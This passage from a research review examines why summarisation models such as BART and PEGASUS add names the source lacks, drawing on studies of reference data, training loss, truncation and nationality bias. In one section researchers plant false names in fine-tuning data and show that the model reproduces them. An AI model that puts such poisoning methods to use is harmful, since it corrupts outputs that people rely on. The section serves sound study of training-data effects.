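Part of the gap arises because one study counted entities and the other counted whole summaries. If a summary adds one true name and one false one, half of its additions are true, but the summary as a whole counts as false. BART's summaries averaged about 1.1 unsupported entities each. If true and false ones were distributed independently and at random across the 800 summaries, about 38 per cent of the summaries with an unsupported entity would contain only true ones. That is lower than 51 per cent but far above the 10 per cent for BertS2S.

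Maynez and colleagues also counted errors outside names. "Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor" would be false even with the right first name, because the election had not yet happened. Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier annotators often marked an entire summary when it failed to capture the article's meaning. A marked passage could therefore include entities that the article supported.

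The two studies also used different models. In the first study, 3 to 7 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were true for the models without pretraining, and 10 per cent were true for BertS2S. BART's pretraining covered the whole encoder-decoder model, including the cross-attention, so its additions may well have been more accurate. But neither study included the other's model, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

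How the two studies treated unverifiable claims probably explains little of the difference between their results. Both required evidence that an addition was true, so either could count a correct detail about an obscure local event against the model. Both are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of additions that are true. The first study's test was somewhat stricter because it required a unanimous verdict.

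### News summaries that stay closer to the article

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, examined BART's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They generated 77 candidate summaries for each article and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They took 290 entities from 50 of these summaries, 145 that matched the article exactly and 145 that did not, and three annotators checked all of them.

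Most of the 145 entities without an exact match were harmless. The published percentages imply that about 86 were misspellings or other forms of something in the article, such as a date written differently. That leaves 59 that were absent from the article. Annotators could infer 17 of these, as a reader can infer the USA from New York, and labelled the other 42 hallucinations. These 42 make up 71 per cent of the absent entities, which is the study's main figure, but only 29 per cent of all 145.

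Akani and colleagues call an entity a hallucination if the article does not imply it, even if outside sources would confirm it, so their 71 per cent can include true names. It does not conflict with the finding that half of BART's unsupported entities on XSum were true. It is also a poor guide to how often BART adds names to this kind of summary, because the sample deliberately included as many unmatched entities as matched ones.

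The baseline results from Akani and colleagues' test of a method for choosing among candidate summaries are a better guide to frequency. With ordinary beam search, 0.5 per cent of the entities in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries were absent from the article, compared with 27.7 per cent on XSum. At least one such entity appeared in 3.9 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 52.5 per cent of the XSum ones. The rate can therefore differ greatly between news datasets even when the model design is the same.

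Even on XSum, automatic counts for BART vary widely. Nan and colleagues, who used lenient matching and a filtered test set, found only 6.4 per cent of names unmatched, while Cao and colleagues found 42 per cent of entities missing from the source. Cao and colleagues' hand-labelled figure of 30 per cent is more reliable than the automatic counts because the annotators could recognise aliases and inferences.

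### Can software tell true additions from false ones?

String matching can show that a name is missing from the source, but not whether it is true. Cao and colleagues built a detector for this purpose from two probabilities. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the entity when it sees only the rest of the summary. The posterior is the probability when a second model sees the article as well. If the entity e consists of tokens e₁ to eₙ, c is the rest of the summary and x is the source, then

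prior = ∏ₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c)

posterior = ∏ₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c, x)

Both models are versions of BART that fill in a masked entity using the words on either side of it. Cao and colleagues trained the posterior model by fine-tuning BART on articles paired with reference summaries in which one entity was masked. They expected the article to make a true entity more probable and to have little effect on the probability of a false one. In their data, the average posterior probability was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true unsupported ones and 0.133 for false ones.

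A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each entity using the prior, the posterior, and an overlap value, which is 1 if the entity appears in the source and 0 if it does not. It finds the labelled examples with the most similar values and assigns the most common label among them.

One of BART's summaries says that a chameleon was found in "a Cardiff park". The article mentions Marl Park and the charity RSPCA Cymru ("Cymru" is Welsh for Wales) but not Cardiff. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

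1. Without the article, many cities would fit, so "Cardiff" has a prior of 0.02.
2. The Welsh clues in the article raise its posterior to 0.60.
3. Cardiff is not in the article, so the entity's three values are (0.02, 0.60, 0).
4. A labelled entity with values (0.05, 0.55, 0) is at a distance of √(0.03² + 0.05²), or about 0.06. One with the same probabilities as "Cardiff" that did appear in its article would be at a distance of 1, so the closest neighbours are mostly entities missing from their sources.
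5. If 24 of the 30 nearest neighbours are true, the classifier labels "Cardiff" true, with a confidence of 24/30, or 0.8.

A second classifier uses the same values to decide whether the entity is supported. Here it would probably label "Cardiff" unsupported, even though the entity is true. If "Waverley" consisted of two tokens with posteriors of 0.05 and 0.90, its posterior would be their product, 0.045, and most of its neighbours would probably be false.

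On the test data, the detector classified 91.0 per cent of entities correctly as true or false, compared with 81.3 per cent for a rule that treats every entity missing from the source as false. Calling every entity true would have been correct about 85 per cent of the time, so the detector's gain over that simpler rule was only about 6 percentage points. The detector was 92.9 per cent accurate at deciding whether an entity was supported, which was no better than simple word overlap.

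The detector is weakest on unsupported entities. When Cao and colleagues used it to sort entities into three groups, 61 per cent of those it labelled unsupported but true were labelled correctly. It found only 56 per cent of the false ones. On entities they extracted from the earlier study's annotations, its accuracy in judging truth fell to 78.5 per cent, though those labels were less reliable. A high posterior means that a name is predictable from the article, but false names can be predictable too. The detector could help to rank names for checking, but it is not accurate enough to decide which additions to keep.

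### Should a summary add true background?

Honovich and colleagues hold that a summary should be judged only against its source, even if what it adds is correct. They argue that agreement with a source is better defined than truth, because judgements of truth depend on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination in large language models, uses the same rule for summarisation. Under this rule, a system needs no outside knowledge, and a reader can check every name against the document.

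Annotators also disagreed about summaries by newer models. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 660 summaries by ten language models, with a separate "benign" category for unsupported content that a reader would accept or welcome. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted, and fell to 0.68 when benign summaries were included and counted as acceptable. The ranking of models also depended on which categories counted as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted content counted, but joint seventh when benign and questionable content did too. The passages were short, and the researchers had selected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

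The strict rule has a drawback, because people add background for good reasons. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a sports report, which is more engaging if the writer understands the game. Cao and colleagues argue that including Juncker's title helps a reader who does not know who he is.

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, looked for possible sources of such background. Between 60 and 79 per cent of the entities in XSum's reference summaries, depending on the type, did not appear in the article. For places, 59.9 per cent were missing, and 31.6 per cent of those were directly linked to an entity in the article by Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, the reference summary of an article about a fire in Wimblington mentions Cambridgeshire, which Wikidata lists as the village's county.

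Some of these places would count as supported, like Portugal in the summary about the beach near Lisbon. Whether a detail is implied or is added background depends on how much knowledge one assumes. Wikidata links also do not show which fact is the right one to add. Following one link from each entity produced an average of 790 facts per article, most of them irrelevant to the summary.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether a model could choose among such facts. A version of T5 wrote a summary, software masked its entities, and a second model with a memory of Wikidata facts filled the gaps. Among entities missing from the source, the share that matched the reference rose from 68.7 to 73.4 per cent for places, but fell from 80.0 to 76.1 per cent for people and from 66.8 to 50.1 per cent for organisations. An entity can be correct without matching the reference, so the researchers also collected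 288 human comparisons. Annotators preferred the revised entity in 26.7 per cent of them and the original in 22.3 per cent, and judged both wrong in 31.3 per cent.

A system that adds background therefore needs a reliable source of facts and a way to select the relevant ones. The facts must also fit the date of the document. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president at the time of their study, which would be wrong for many older articles in these datasets.

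### Additions in long legal documents

The counts so far come from short texts, mostly BBC news. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, studied European Union legal acts averaging 12,000 tokens and French legal news documents averaging 8,325. They report that 66 per cent of the entities in expert-written summaries of the EU acts were absent from the source, although their counts by type add up to 62 per cent. The figure for the French documents was 68 per cent.

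Many of these additions are related laws. One EU regulation from March 2019 sets out what companies must disclose when they offer securities to the public. The expert summary also lists a 2020 regulation that amends it, which the original could not have mentioned. The case for adding this is stronger than for adding a politician's title, because a lawyer who relied on a summary without it might apply outdated rules.

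Bendahman and colleagues fine-tuned LED to write such summaries. On the EU acts, only 24 per cent of the entities in its output matched the source, whereas Rehman and colleagues measured over 93 per cent for LED on PubMed. Part of the difference may come from how laws are cited, since one wrong digit or a different citation form can prevent a match. But the experts' summaries also gave LED many examples of additions to imitate.

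To guide these additions, the researchers built a graph linking documents that shared entities or subjects. For each document, they selected 20 entities from nearby documents and placed them before the text, in training and when generating summaries. In one version, the training lists also included entities that the experts had added. This raised the share of LED's entities that matched the source to 34 per cent. The share that matched experts' additions found elsewhere in the dataset rose from 4 to 8 per cent.

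Even then, the published averages imply that the experts had also added only about a fifth of the entities that LED added. The paper labels every entity missing from the expert summary "non-factual", but some may have been true, and no legal expert checked the output. Others were clearly wrong. For example, in a summary of Regulation 2017/1938, on the security of gas supplies, LED gave the main document's number as 2017/1939.

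## Why does fine-tuning teach models to add names?

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference summaries, many of which contain names that are not in the source. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from XSum. An article about a rugby player who has re-signed for Bristol calls him only "Lam", but the reference summary calls him "Jack Lam". To match the reference, a model has to produce a first name that is not in the article.

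### Unsupported names in reference summaries

Nan and colleagues calculated precision-source for the reference summaries in three news datasets. It was 96.6 per cent for CNN/DailyMail, 90.5 per cent for Newsroom and about 79 per cent for XSum. Even under their lenient matching rule, about one in five names in XSum's references has no match in the article. About a third of the training examples contain at least one such name.

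XSum's figure is low because it uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary. News writers often give a person's full name once, at the start, and only the surname after that. Removing the first sentence from the article can therefore remove the only mention of a first name such as "Jack". The name in the summary is still correct, since the complete article supports it.

For long documents, *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) reports 70.9 per cent for PubMed and 39.1 per cent for arXiv. Xiao and Carenini apparently counted more strictly than Nan and colleagues, because their figures for the same news datasets are much lower. They also found more entities per summary, probably because they included dates and numbers. The table gives precision-source, in per cent, for the references and for the summaries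 by models trained on them.

| Dataset | References (Nan and colleagues) | BART's summaries (Nan and colleagues) | References (Xiao and Carenini) | PEGASUS's summaries (Xiao and Carenini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.6 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 89.9 |
| Newsroom | 90.5 | 97.0 | – | – |
| XSum | 79.3 | 93.6 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| PubMed | – | – | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| arXiv | – | – | 39.1 | 52.7 |

GovReport seems to have no equivalent figure. In the other datasets, models mostly add more names where the references add more. BART's scores come from Nan and colleagues' filtered test sets, so they are probably somewhat too favourable.

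The arXiv figure is compatible with the finding that 92 per cent of the words in arXiv's references match the source, because names make up a small part of an abstract. Xiao and Carenini's averages imply about 3.7 unmatched entities in a 272-word arXiv abstract, or one every 74 words. In XSum there is one every 13 words. The two datasets have almost the same precision-source, but training on XSum exposes a model to unmatched names far more often per word of target text.

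Hospital records have a similar problem. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, used doctors' summaries of hospital stays as references and each patient's earlier notes, averaging about 7,500 tokens, as sources. Only 60 per cent of the entities in the references had a match in the notes, even when synonyms counted as matches. According to one reference, a patient received Robitussin and codeine for a cough, while the matching passages in the notes mention the cough but neither drug.

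### How the loss rewards a guess

Fine-tuning minimises the maximum-likelihood loss, −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), so each reference token yₜ adds −log p to the total. The formula has no term for whether yₜ occurs in the source x, so a name that is missing from the source counts in the same way as one that appears there.

If the model gives the unsupported name "Jack" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Raising the probability to 0.20 cuts the loss by 3.0, to 1.6. Raising the probability of a copied word from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts that word's loss by less than 0.1. The improvement on "Jack" therefore lowers the total loss more than thirty such improvements on copied words.

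Guessing has a cost when the guess is wrong, but the average loss can still fall. Suppose that 100 training articles look alike to the model at some point in the summary. In 20 of them the reference continues with "UK", although no article mentions it. If the model gives "UK" a probability of p each time, the average loss from deciding between "UK" and anything else is

−0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p)

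The loss is 0.93 when the model gives the name a probability p of 0.01, falls to 0.50 at p = 0.20, and rises again to 0.69 at p = 0.50. It is lowest when p equals the frequency of the name in the references, so training moves p towards that frequency.

Decoding can then turn an occasional addition into a regular one. If "UK" has a probability of 0.20 and the other 0.80 is spread over many words, "UK" may be the most probable token. In that case, greedy decoding would write "UK" for all 100 articles, even though only 20 references contained it.

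The model also can't lower its loss by writing a different sentence that needs no name, because only the reference's own tokens earn credit.

A set phrase in medical summaries is a clear example of this behaviour. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, fine-tuned BART on short abstracts of Cochrane medical reviews paired with expert-written summaries. Some of these summaries include a statement that the evidence is current to a certain date, but the abstract does not give that date. The fine-tuned models learned to include the statement and filled in incorrect dates. Nan and colleagues' count of names does not include dates, but the loss is computed the same way for both.

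### Truncation creates the same mismatch

This problem can arise in long documents even when the full source supports every name in the reference. Suppose the audit report about the Port Ansley bridge runs to 9,000 words and mentions the Kessler Foundation only near the end. The reference says the foundation will pay. A model that reads only the first 1,024 tokens never receives the name, so training rewards it for guessing a likely funder. Checking the reference against the full report would not reveal the problem, because the reference's precision-source would be 100 per cent.

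Koh and colleagues measured how much content is lost when source documents are truncated. They sampled 700 pairs of documents and reference summaries from arXiv and 100 from GovReport. For each sentence in a reference summary, annotators looked for the earliest source paragraph containing the idea needed to write it. If that paragraph lies beyond the input limit, the model has to write the sentence without it.

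| Input limit (tokens) | Share of summary content beyond the limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 80% |
| 4,000 | About 40% |
| 8,000 | About 20% |

In both datasets, the second thousand tokens held more of the needed content than the first thousand, so a limit of about 1,000 tokens excludes an especially useful part of the document.

These percentages refer to ideas. The share of names lost is probably smaller, because a report may name an agency on its first page and give the findings about it much later. Huang and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words that occur in both the source and the reference. Only about 10 per cent of these pairs in arXiv, and a little over 18 per cent in GovReport, first appeared in the second half of the document. Much of the summary's wording therefore appears earlier than the ideas it expresses. Neither study counted names separately.

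Huang and colleagues argue that training on truncated documents makes hallucination worse. In their human evaluation, 20.1 per cent of the sentences in PubMed summaries contained fabricated content when the model's input limit was 1,024 tokens, compared with 3.5 per cent when it was 10,240. On GovReport, the rate fell only from 15.2 to 11.5 per cent. These results are consistent with the argument but do not isolate the effect of training. The longer-input models also received more of each document at test time, which could itself reduce fabrication.

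### When the habit appears

Goyal and colleagues followed BART and PEGASUS through fine-tuning on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a set of radio interviews from MediaSum. They saved each model at ten stages and had every version summarise the same 800 documents. They also recorded the probabilities the models gave to the words in reference summaries.

At the start of fine-tuning, the models copied heavily from the source, probably because pretraining had taught them to. On XSum, BART's summaries became about as abstractive as the references after 10 per cent of training. As training continued, the rate of factual errors on XSum gradually increased, even though the summaries were no longer becoming more abstractive. Goyal and colleagues had expected the rate to fall. The increase suggests that the models were learning to add unsupported material separately from learning to paraphrase. However, the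 error rates come from an automatic classifier and cover all factual errors, not only added names.

BART's ROUGE-1 score on XSum kept improving over the same period, from 41.9 at 10 per cent of training to 44.7 at the end. Someone who chose the version with the best ROUGE score would therefore tend to choose a late one, which makes more errors.

The word probabilities follow a similar order. For an article about a suspect package at a political office in Belfast, BART soon gave a high probability to "package" in the reference summary, but it learned "Party" later and with less confidence. Goyal and colleagues count "Party" as hallucinated, though a reader who knows the Alliance Party could infer the word from the article's mention of an Alliance politician. "Jack" is a clearer case, and late in training it was still among the half of tokens with the highest loss.

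Some unsupported tokens become easy to predict because of the words before them. The reference for the Lam article calls him a "flanker", which the tokeniser splits into "flank" and "er". "Flank" had a high loss and "er" a low one. Once a model has guessed the start of an unsupported word or name, it may predict the rest with high confidence.

Flores and Cohan measured the loss on entity tokens in five datasets, before fine-tuning and after one pass through the training data. None of the five has long documents, and two of them, ASSET and MedEasi, pair sentences with simpler versions. The second column below is calculated from the number of training examples left after the researchers removed every example with an unsupported entity.

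| Dataset | References with an unsupported entity | Loss on unsupported entities, before → after | Loss on supported entities, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 93% | 2.45 → 1.59 | 0.60 → 0.33 |
| XSum | 46% | 1.87 → 0.95 | 1.93 → 1.35 |
| MedEasi | 39% | 2.23 → 2.07 | 0.77 → 0.44 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 35% | 2.91 → 1.84 | 2.08 → 1.45 |
| ASSET | 9% | 2.55 → 3.39 | 0.66 → 0.30 |

On Cochrane, the change is equivalent to raising the probability of an unsupported token from about 0.09 to 0.20. On ASSET, where unsupported entities are rare, it fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. One would expect this if models learn from the references how often to add entities. The pattern is not perfect, since the loss on MedEasi barely changed. Some of the improvement in loss may also be memorisation, because the researchers measured it on training examples.

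XSum is the only dataset in which unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on XSum, which may explain the reversal. If so, the result fits the finding that models learn unsupported material late in training.

### What remains when the references are clean?

If unsupported names in references were the only cause, fine-tuning on clean references would stop models from adding names. Nan and colleagues tested this on short news by removing the XSum examples whose references had unmatched names. BART's precision-source rose from 93.6 to 98.2 per cent, so the share of unmatched names fell from 6.4 to 1.8 per cent. For the coffee article, the retrained model wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA, and named no country.

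More unmatched names remained in summaries of research papers. Xiao and Carenini trained and tested PEGASUS only on examples in which every entity in the reference summary matched the source. Its precision-source, the share of entities in the generated summaries that match the source, was 73.6 per cent on PubMed and 68.1 per cent on arXiv, compared with 67.0 and 52.7 per cent when they used all the examples. About a quarter to a third of the entities were still unmatched.

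Several things could explain this remainder. Xiao and Carenini's strict matching may have rejected legitimate variants of names. Their clean PubMed set also had only about 32,000 training examples, compared with 120,000 in the full set. Truncation may also have contributed, because they matched each abstract against the whole paper. If PEGASUS received only its usual 1,000 or so tokens, many of the "clean" references would still have contained names missing from its input.

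The study of hospital records is a better test for long documents. Adams and colleagues trained a second model to rewrite unsupported sentences in the references to agree with the notes. They then fine-tuned LED on either the original or the rewritten references and tested each resulting model on the same 1,190 hospital stays. With the original references, 36.8 per cent of the entities in LED's summaries were unsupported, close to the 40 per cent in the references. With rewritten references, the figure was between 3.8 and 5.6 per cent, depending on the version. A clinician compared summaries of ten stays for consistency with the notes and gave the original model an average of 1.5 out of 5 and a model trained on rewritten references 3.5.

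This is strong evidence that references cause most of the unsupported entities in that setting, since the model design and test documents stayed the same. But the rewritten references were also closer in wording to the notes, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching LED to copy more.

The hospital study also shows that the loss on the names themselves is only part of the mechanism. In one version, the researchers kept the original references but ignored the loss on every unsupported entity. LED was no longer trained directly to predict those entities, yet 33.8 per cent of the entities in its summaries were still unsupported, probably because it was still trained on the words around them. A model that learns to write "she was given" and "for her cough" still has to put something in between, and a drug name fits naturally.

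## Where do the added names come from?

If a summary's wording requires a name that is not in the source, the name must come from the training data, either the reference summaries or the much larger pretraining text. Researchers have tried to tell these origins apart by removing the source, changing the names in it, or planting false names in the training data.

### What BART writes without the article

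Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, compared BART's predictions with and without an article. They first had a fine-tuned BART summarise the article as usual. At each token of the summary, they then recorded the probabilities that three versions gave to every possible next token:

1. the fine-tuned model with the full article
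2. the same fine-tuned model with no article, only the summary so far
3. BART before fine-tuning, also with no article

To compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, they added up the differences over the whole vocabulary:

D = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This sum, the L1 distance, is 0 if the two sets are identical and 2 if they give probability to entirely different tokens.

One of Xu and Durrett's examples is an article about the London mayoral election. BART's summary begins with David Cameron urging Londoners to vote Conservative, and later mentions "Labour's Sadiq Khan". After "Sadiq", all three versions gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99, so the distances are at most 0.02. The article does mention Khan, but BART did not need the article to complete the name. The first name depended more on the article. When Xu and Durrett masked "Khan" in the article, the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq"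 fell from 0.97 to 0.38.

After "David", the probability of "Cameron" was 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it, a difference of 0.98. The combined probability of all the other tokens was 0.01 with the article and 0.99 without it, which adds at least another 0.98. The distance is therefore at least 1.96.

BART's prediction of "Cameron" depended on the article, but the model may not have copied the name from there. The passage that Xu and Durrett print calls him only "the prime minister". When they gave the fine-tuned model just the word "minister", the probability of "Cameron" after "David" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. The model took the office from the article and linked it to a name it had learned in training. This association produced the right name here, but it could produce a false one in an article about a later prime minister.

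Xu and Durrett sorted the tokens in BART's XSum summaries by their two distances from the prediction with the full article.

| Type of token | Distance without article, before fine-tuning | Distance without article, after fine-tuning | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-dependent | Over 0.5 | Over 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Language-model-like | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Pretraining | Up to 0.5 | 1.5 or more | 2.5% |
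| Fine-tuning | 1.5 or more | Up to 0.5 | 2.1% |

About 8 per cent of tokens fell between these groups. Half of the language-model-like tokens were prepositions and words such as "the", but the group also included "Obama" when it followed "Barack". Proper nouns made up 37 per cent of the small pretraining group, compared with 14 per cent of all tokens. Even so, the published percentages imply that about three quarters of proper-noun tokens were source-dependent.

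These shares cover all the names BART wrote. Xu and Durrett did not label which ones the articles supported, so we cannot tell from the table what share of unsupported names came from pretraining or fine-tuning. An unsupported name can also be source-dependent. For example, BART's summary of an article about mountain-bike racing names the UCI, cycling's governing body, which the article does not mention. The name's probability was 0.09 and 0.16 when BART was given each of two sentences about the race separately, and 0.71 when it was given both.

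The method also cannot show that a model ignored the article, as Xu and Durrett acknowledge. If the model makes the same prediction without the article, the article was not necessary for that prediction, but the model may still have used it when it was available.

### Names that models memorise in fine-tuning

Some of the tokens in the fine-tuning group belong to a stock phrase, "in our series of letters from African journalists", which begins about one in 200 of XSum's reference summaries. In XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in CNN/DailyMail. After fine-tuning on XSum, BART can continue the phrase without an input article, which it could not do before.

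Summaries that use the letters phrase can also add a person's name. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, made 20 altered versions of each of 683 news documents and had several models summarise the resulting 13,660. Many summaries by the XSum versions of BART and PEGASUS opened with a variant of the phrase and then credited the text to a named writer. The person BART named most often without a match in the document was Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, who appeared 352 times. Because each original had 20 versions, as few as 18 originals could account for this total.

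Models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail credited CNN contributors instead, such as Bob Greene and David Frum. The documents and the pretrained BART were the same, so these names probably came from the fine-tuning data.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested the effect of fine-tuning data by planting false names in it. In XSum examples where both the article and the reference summary mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in about half of the summaries. In one altered summary, China reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup, although the article describes England's match against Norway. They made three similar swaps, such as Scotland for Wales, and altered about 3 per cent of the training set in total. After fine-tuning on this data, BART made the same substitutions in summaries of new articles.

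This is direct evidence that false names in references can cause a model to write the same names. However, the researchers do not report how often this happened, and the test was strong, since about half of the relevant England examples were false.

The researchers also traced real errors back to training examples. In 18.05 per cent of the summaries by a BART model fine-tuned on New York Times articles, at least one person's name had no word in common with the article. The researchers corrected 20 of these summaries by hand. They briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected summaries and another on the originals, and compared the two copies' losses on every training example. If the copy trained on the corrected summaries had a much higher loss on an example, that example had probably encouraged the error.

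A classifier trained on these scores selected 50,000 examples for removal. Retraining the model without them reduced the share of summaries with an invented person to 5.24 per cent. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by an older tracing method left the share at 17.86 per cent, so having less training data does not explain the improvement.

Most of the invented people therefore depended on a subset of the fine-tuning examples. But those examples may only have taught BART to add a name at certain points, and the names themselves may have come from pretraining.

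### Names that models remember from pretraining

Xu and Durrett's study includes a CNN/DailyMail article about a woman who wanted to copy Kylie Jenner's pout. Without seeing the article, BART before fine-tuning gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 after "Kylie". The fine-tuned model, also without the article, gave 0.99 to "Min", the start of "Minogue". With the article, the fine-tuned model gave "Jenner" 0.80. The two stages of training had produced strong preferences for different surnames, so the article was needed to determine the right one.

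Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's pretraining data included some of the test articles. They searched part of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found text from 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test examples, or 4.5 per cent. Most of the matches they inspected contained large parts of the reference summary, but they could not confirm exactly which pages were in BART's pretraining data. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for cases like "Jenner", and so is general knowledge of which names go together.

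### Nationalities that models infer from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied an association that does not require a model to remember a particular person. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of over 9,000 people from 15 countries. Each paragraph states the person's nationality. They then replaced the person's name with one from another country and changed nothing else.

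One biography describes Antoine Richard, a former French sprinter who was national 100-metre champion five times. In the altered version, his name is replaced with Naoki Tsukahara. In BART's summary of that version, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The biography doesn't mention Japan, so the name alone must have led to these additions.

For each pair of countries, the researchers sampled 400 altered biographies. They counted an error whenever the summary gave the nationality of the new name's original owner instead of the one in the text. The upper part of the table below shows the percentage of summaries with such an error, by the region of the inserted name. The models in the table were fine-tuned on XSum, except in the last two rows, which show results from before fine-tuning.

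| | The Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors in summaries (%)** | | | | |
| BART | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| PEGASUS | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| BART with adapters | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| **Nationality predicted from the name (%)** | | | | |
| BART before fine-tuning | 14.3 | 54.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| PEGASUS before fine-tuning | 12.3 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 15.7 |

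BART made by far the most errors with Asian names. When a Vietnamese name replaced a Japanese one in a biography, 66 per cent of summaries called the person Vietnamese. With Cuban names, the error rate was zero or close to it in every context. European names led to errors in 21 per cent of summaries when the biography was of an Asian or African person, but only 6 per cent when it was of an American or another European.

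PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copied more. Its summaries copied runs averaging about 8.5 tokens from the biography, compared with 2 for BART. A summary that copies "a former athlete from France" is less likely to give a nationality suggested by the person's name instead.

The models might simply have memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names the researchers inserted. To check this, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. BART's error rates were 26 per cent for Chinese names and 32 per cent for Vietnamese ones, but 4 per cent for German and 2 per cent for French ones. This pattern is similar to that in the first test, which suggests that BART associates types of names with countries, though it may also have memorised facts about individuals.

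#### Were the associations there before fine-tuning?

The researchers gave the pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]" and counted a prediction as correct if the person's own country scored highest among all possible countries. BART was right for 92 per cent of Vietnamese names and 89 per cent of Japanese ones. The countries that a model predicted most accurately before fine-tuning tended to be those it later added wrongly to summaries most often. Across the 15 countries, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and the error rate in summaries was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS.

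The name swaps show that a name can cause a model to add a false nationality to a summary. The researchers inferred, with good support, that the association between name and nationality comes from pretraining, but they did not change the pretraining text to see whether the errors changed. A strong association also does not always lead to errors. BART predicted the right country for 35 per cent of African names, but made errors in only 3.7 per cent of the summaries that contained those names.

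It is also unclear why the associations are strongest for Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text may stereotype Asian people, that the spelling of some names may be easier to recognise, or that some languages point to a single country. Japanese names, for example, usually point to Japan, while Swahili is a national language in both Kenya and Tanzania.

#### The rate changed, but the pattern did not

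Fine-tuning BART on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times summaries instead of XSum reduced the nationality errors. But the countries with the strongest associations before fine-tuning still had the most errors, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94.

Adapters had a similar effect. An adapter is a small set of extra layers added to a pretrained model, and fine-tuning changes only these layers. On XSum, adapters cut BART's overall error rate from 12.87 to 6.71 per cent, while its ROUGE-L score fell only from 36.4 to 35.1. The adapter version copied slightly less than the ordinary one, so more copying does not explain the improvement. Training only the decoder's last layer reduced the error rate further, to 4.55 per cent, but ROUGE-L fell to 32.6 and the model copied much longer passages.

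In each version, Asian names had the highest error rate, roughly twice the overall average or more. The order of the lowest rates changed slightly under adapters, where African names had a lower rate than American ones. Changing the fine-tuning method therefore made errors less frequent, but they still tended to involve the same groups of people.

With the adapter, the original weights still contained the associations between names and countries, but the model used them half as often. This suggests that pretraining may largely determine which nationality the model associates with a name, while fine-tuning may largely determine how often it writes a nationality that the source does not support.

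### An attempt to weaken the associations

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to make summaries less sensitive to small differences in the input, such as a change of name. During fine-tuning, their method alters the encoder's output before it reaches the decoder. If e is the encoder's output and L is the loss on the reference summary, the altered output is

e′ = e + ε · sgn(∂L/∂e)

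The derivative measures how the loss would change if each number in e became slightly larger. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that makes the reference less probable. The researchers set ε to 0.01. The model must then learn to produce the same reference from this less helpful version of the source.

The method reduced BART's nationality error rate from 5.61 to 1.76 per cent. A simpler approach, which added paraphrased articles to the training data, reduced it only to 3.96 per cent. Under the first method, Asian names still had the highest error rate, at 4.42 per cent, down from 13.41. This is about 2.5 times the overall rate, almost the same ratio as before, so this method also reduced errors much more than it changed their pattern.

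Despite this improvement, BART's ROUGE-1 score on XSum fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether the new model copied more, which could explain part of the reduction. Their ordinary BART model also had less than half the error rate that Ladhak and colleagues found, even though both studies fine-tuned BART on XSum and used the same collection of biographies. The two studies' error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

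### When the original name comes back

To test summaries for gender bias, Steen and Markert replaced the first names in their news documents with common American ones, changed pronouns and titles to match, and left surnames alone. A document about Mikhail Gorbachev might then refer to "Robert Gorbachev".

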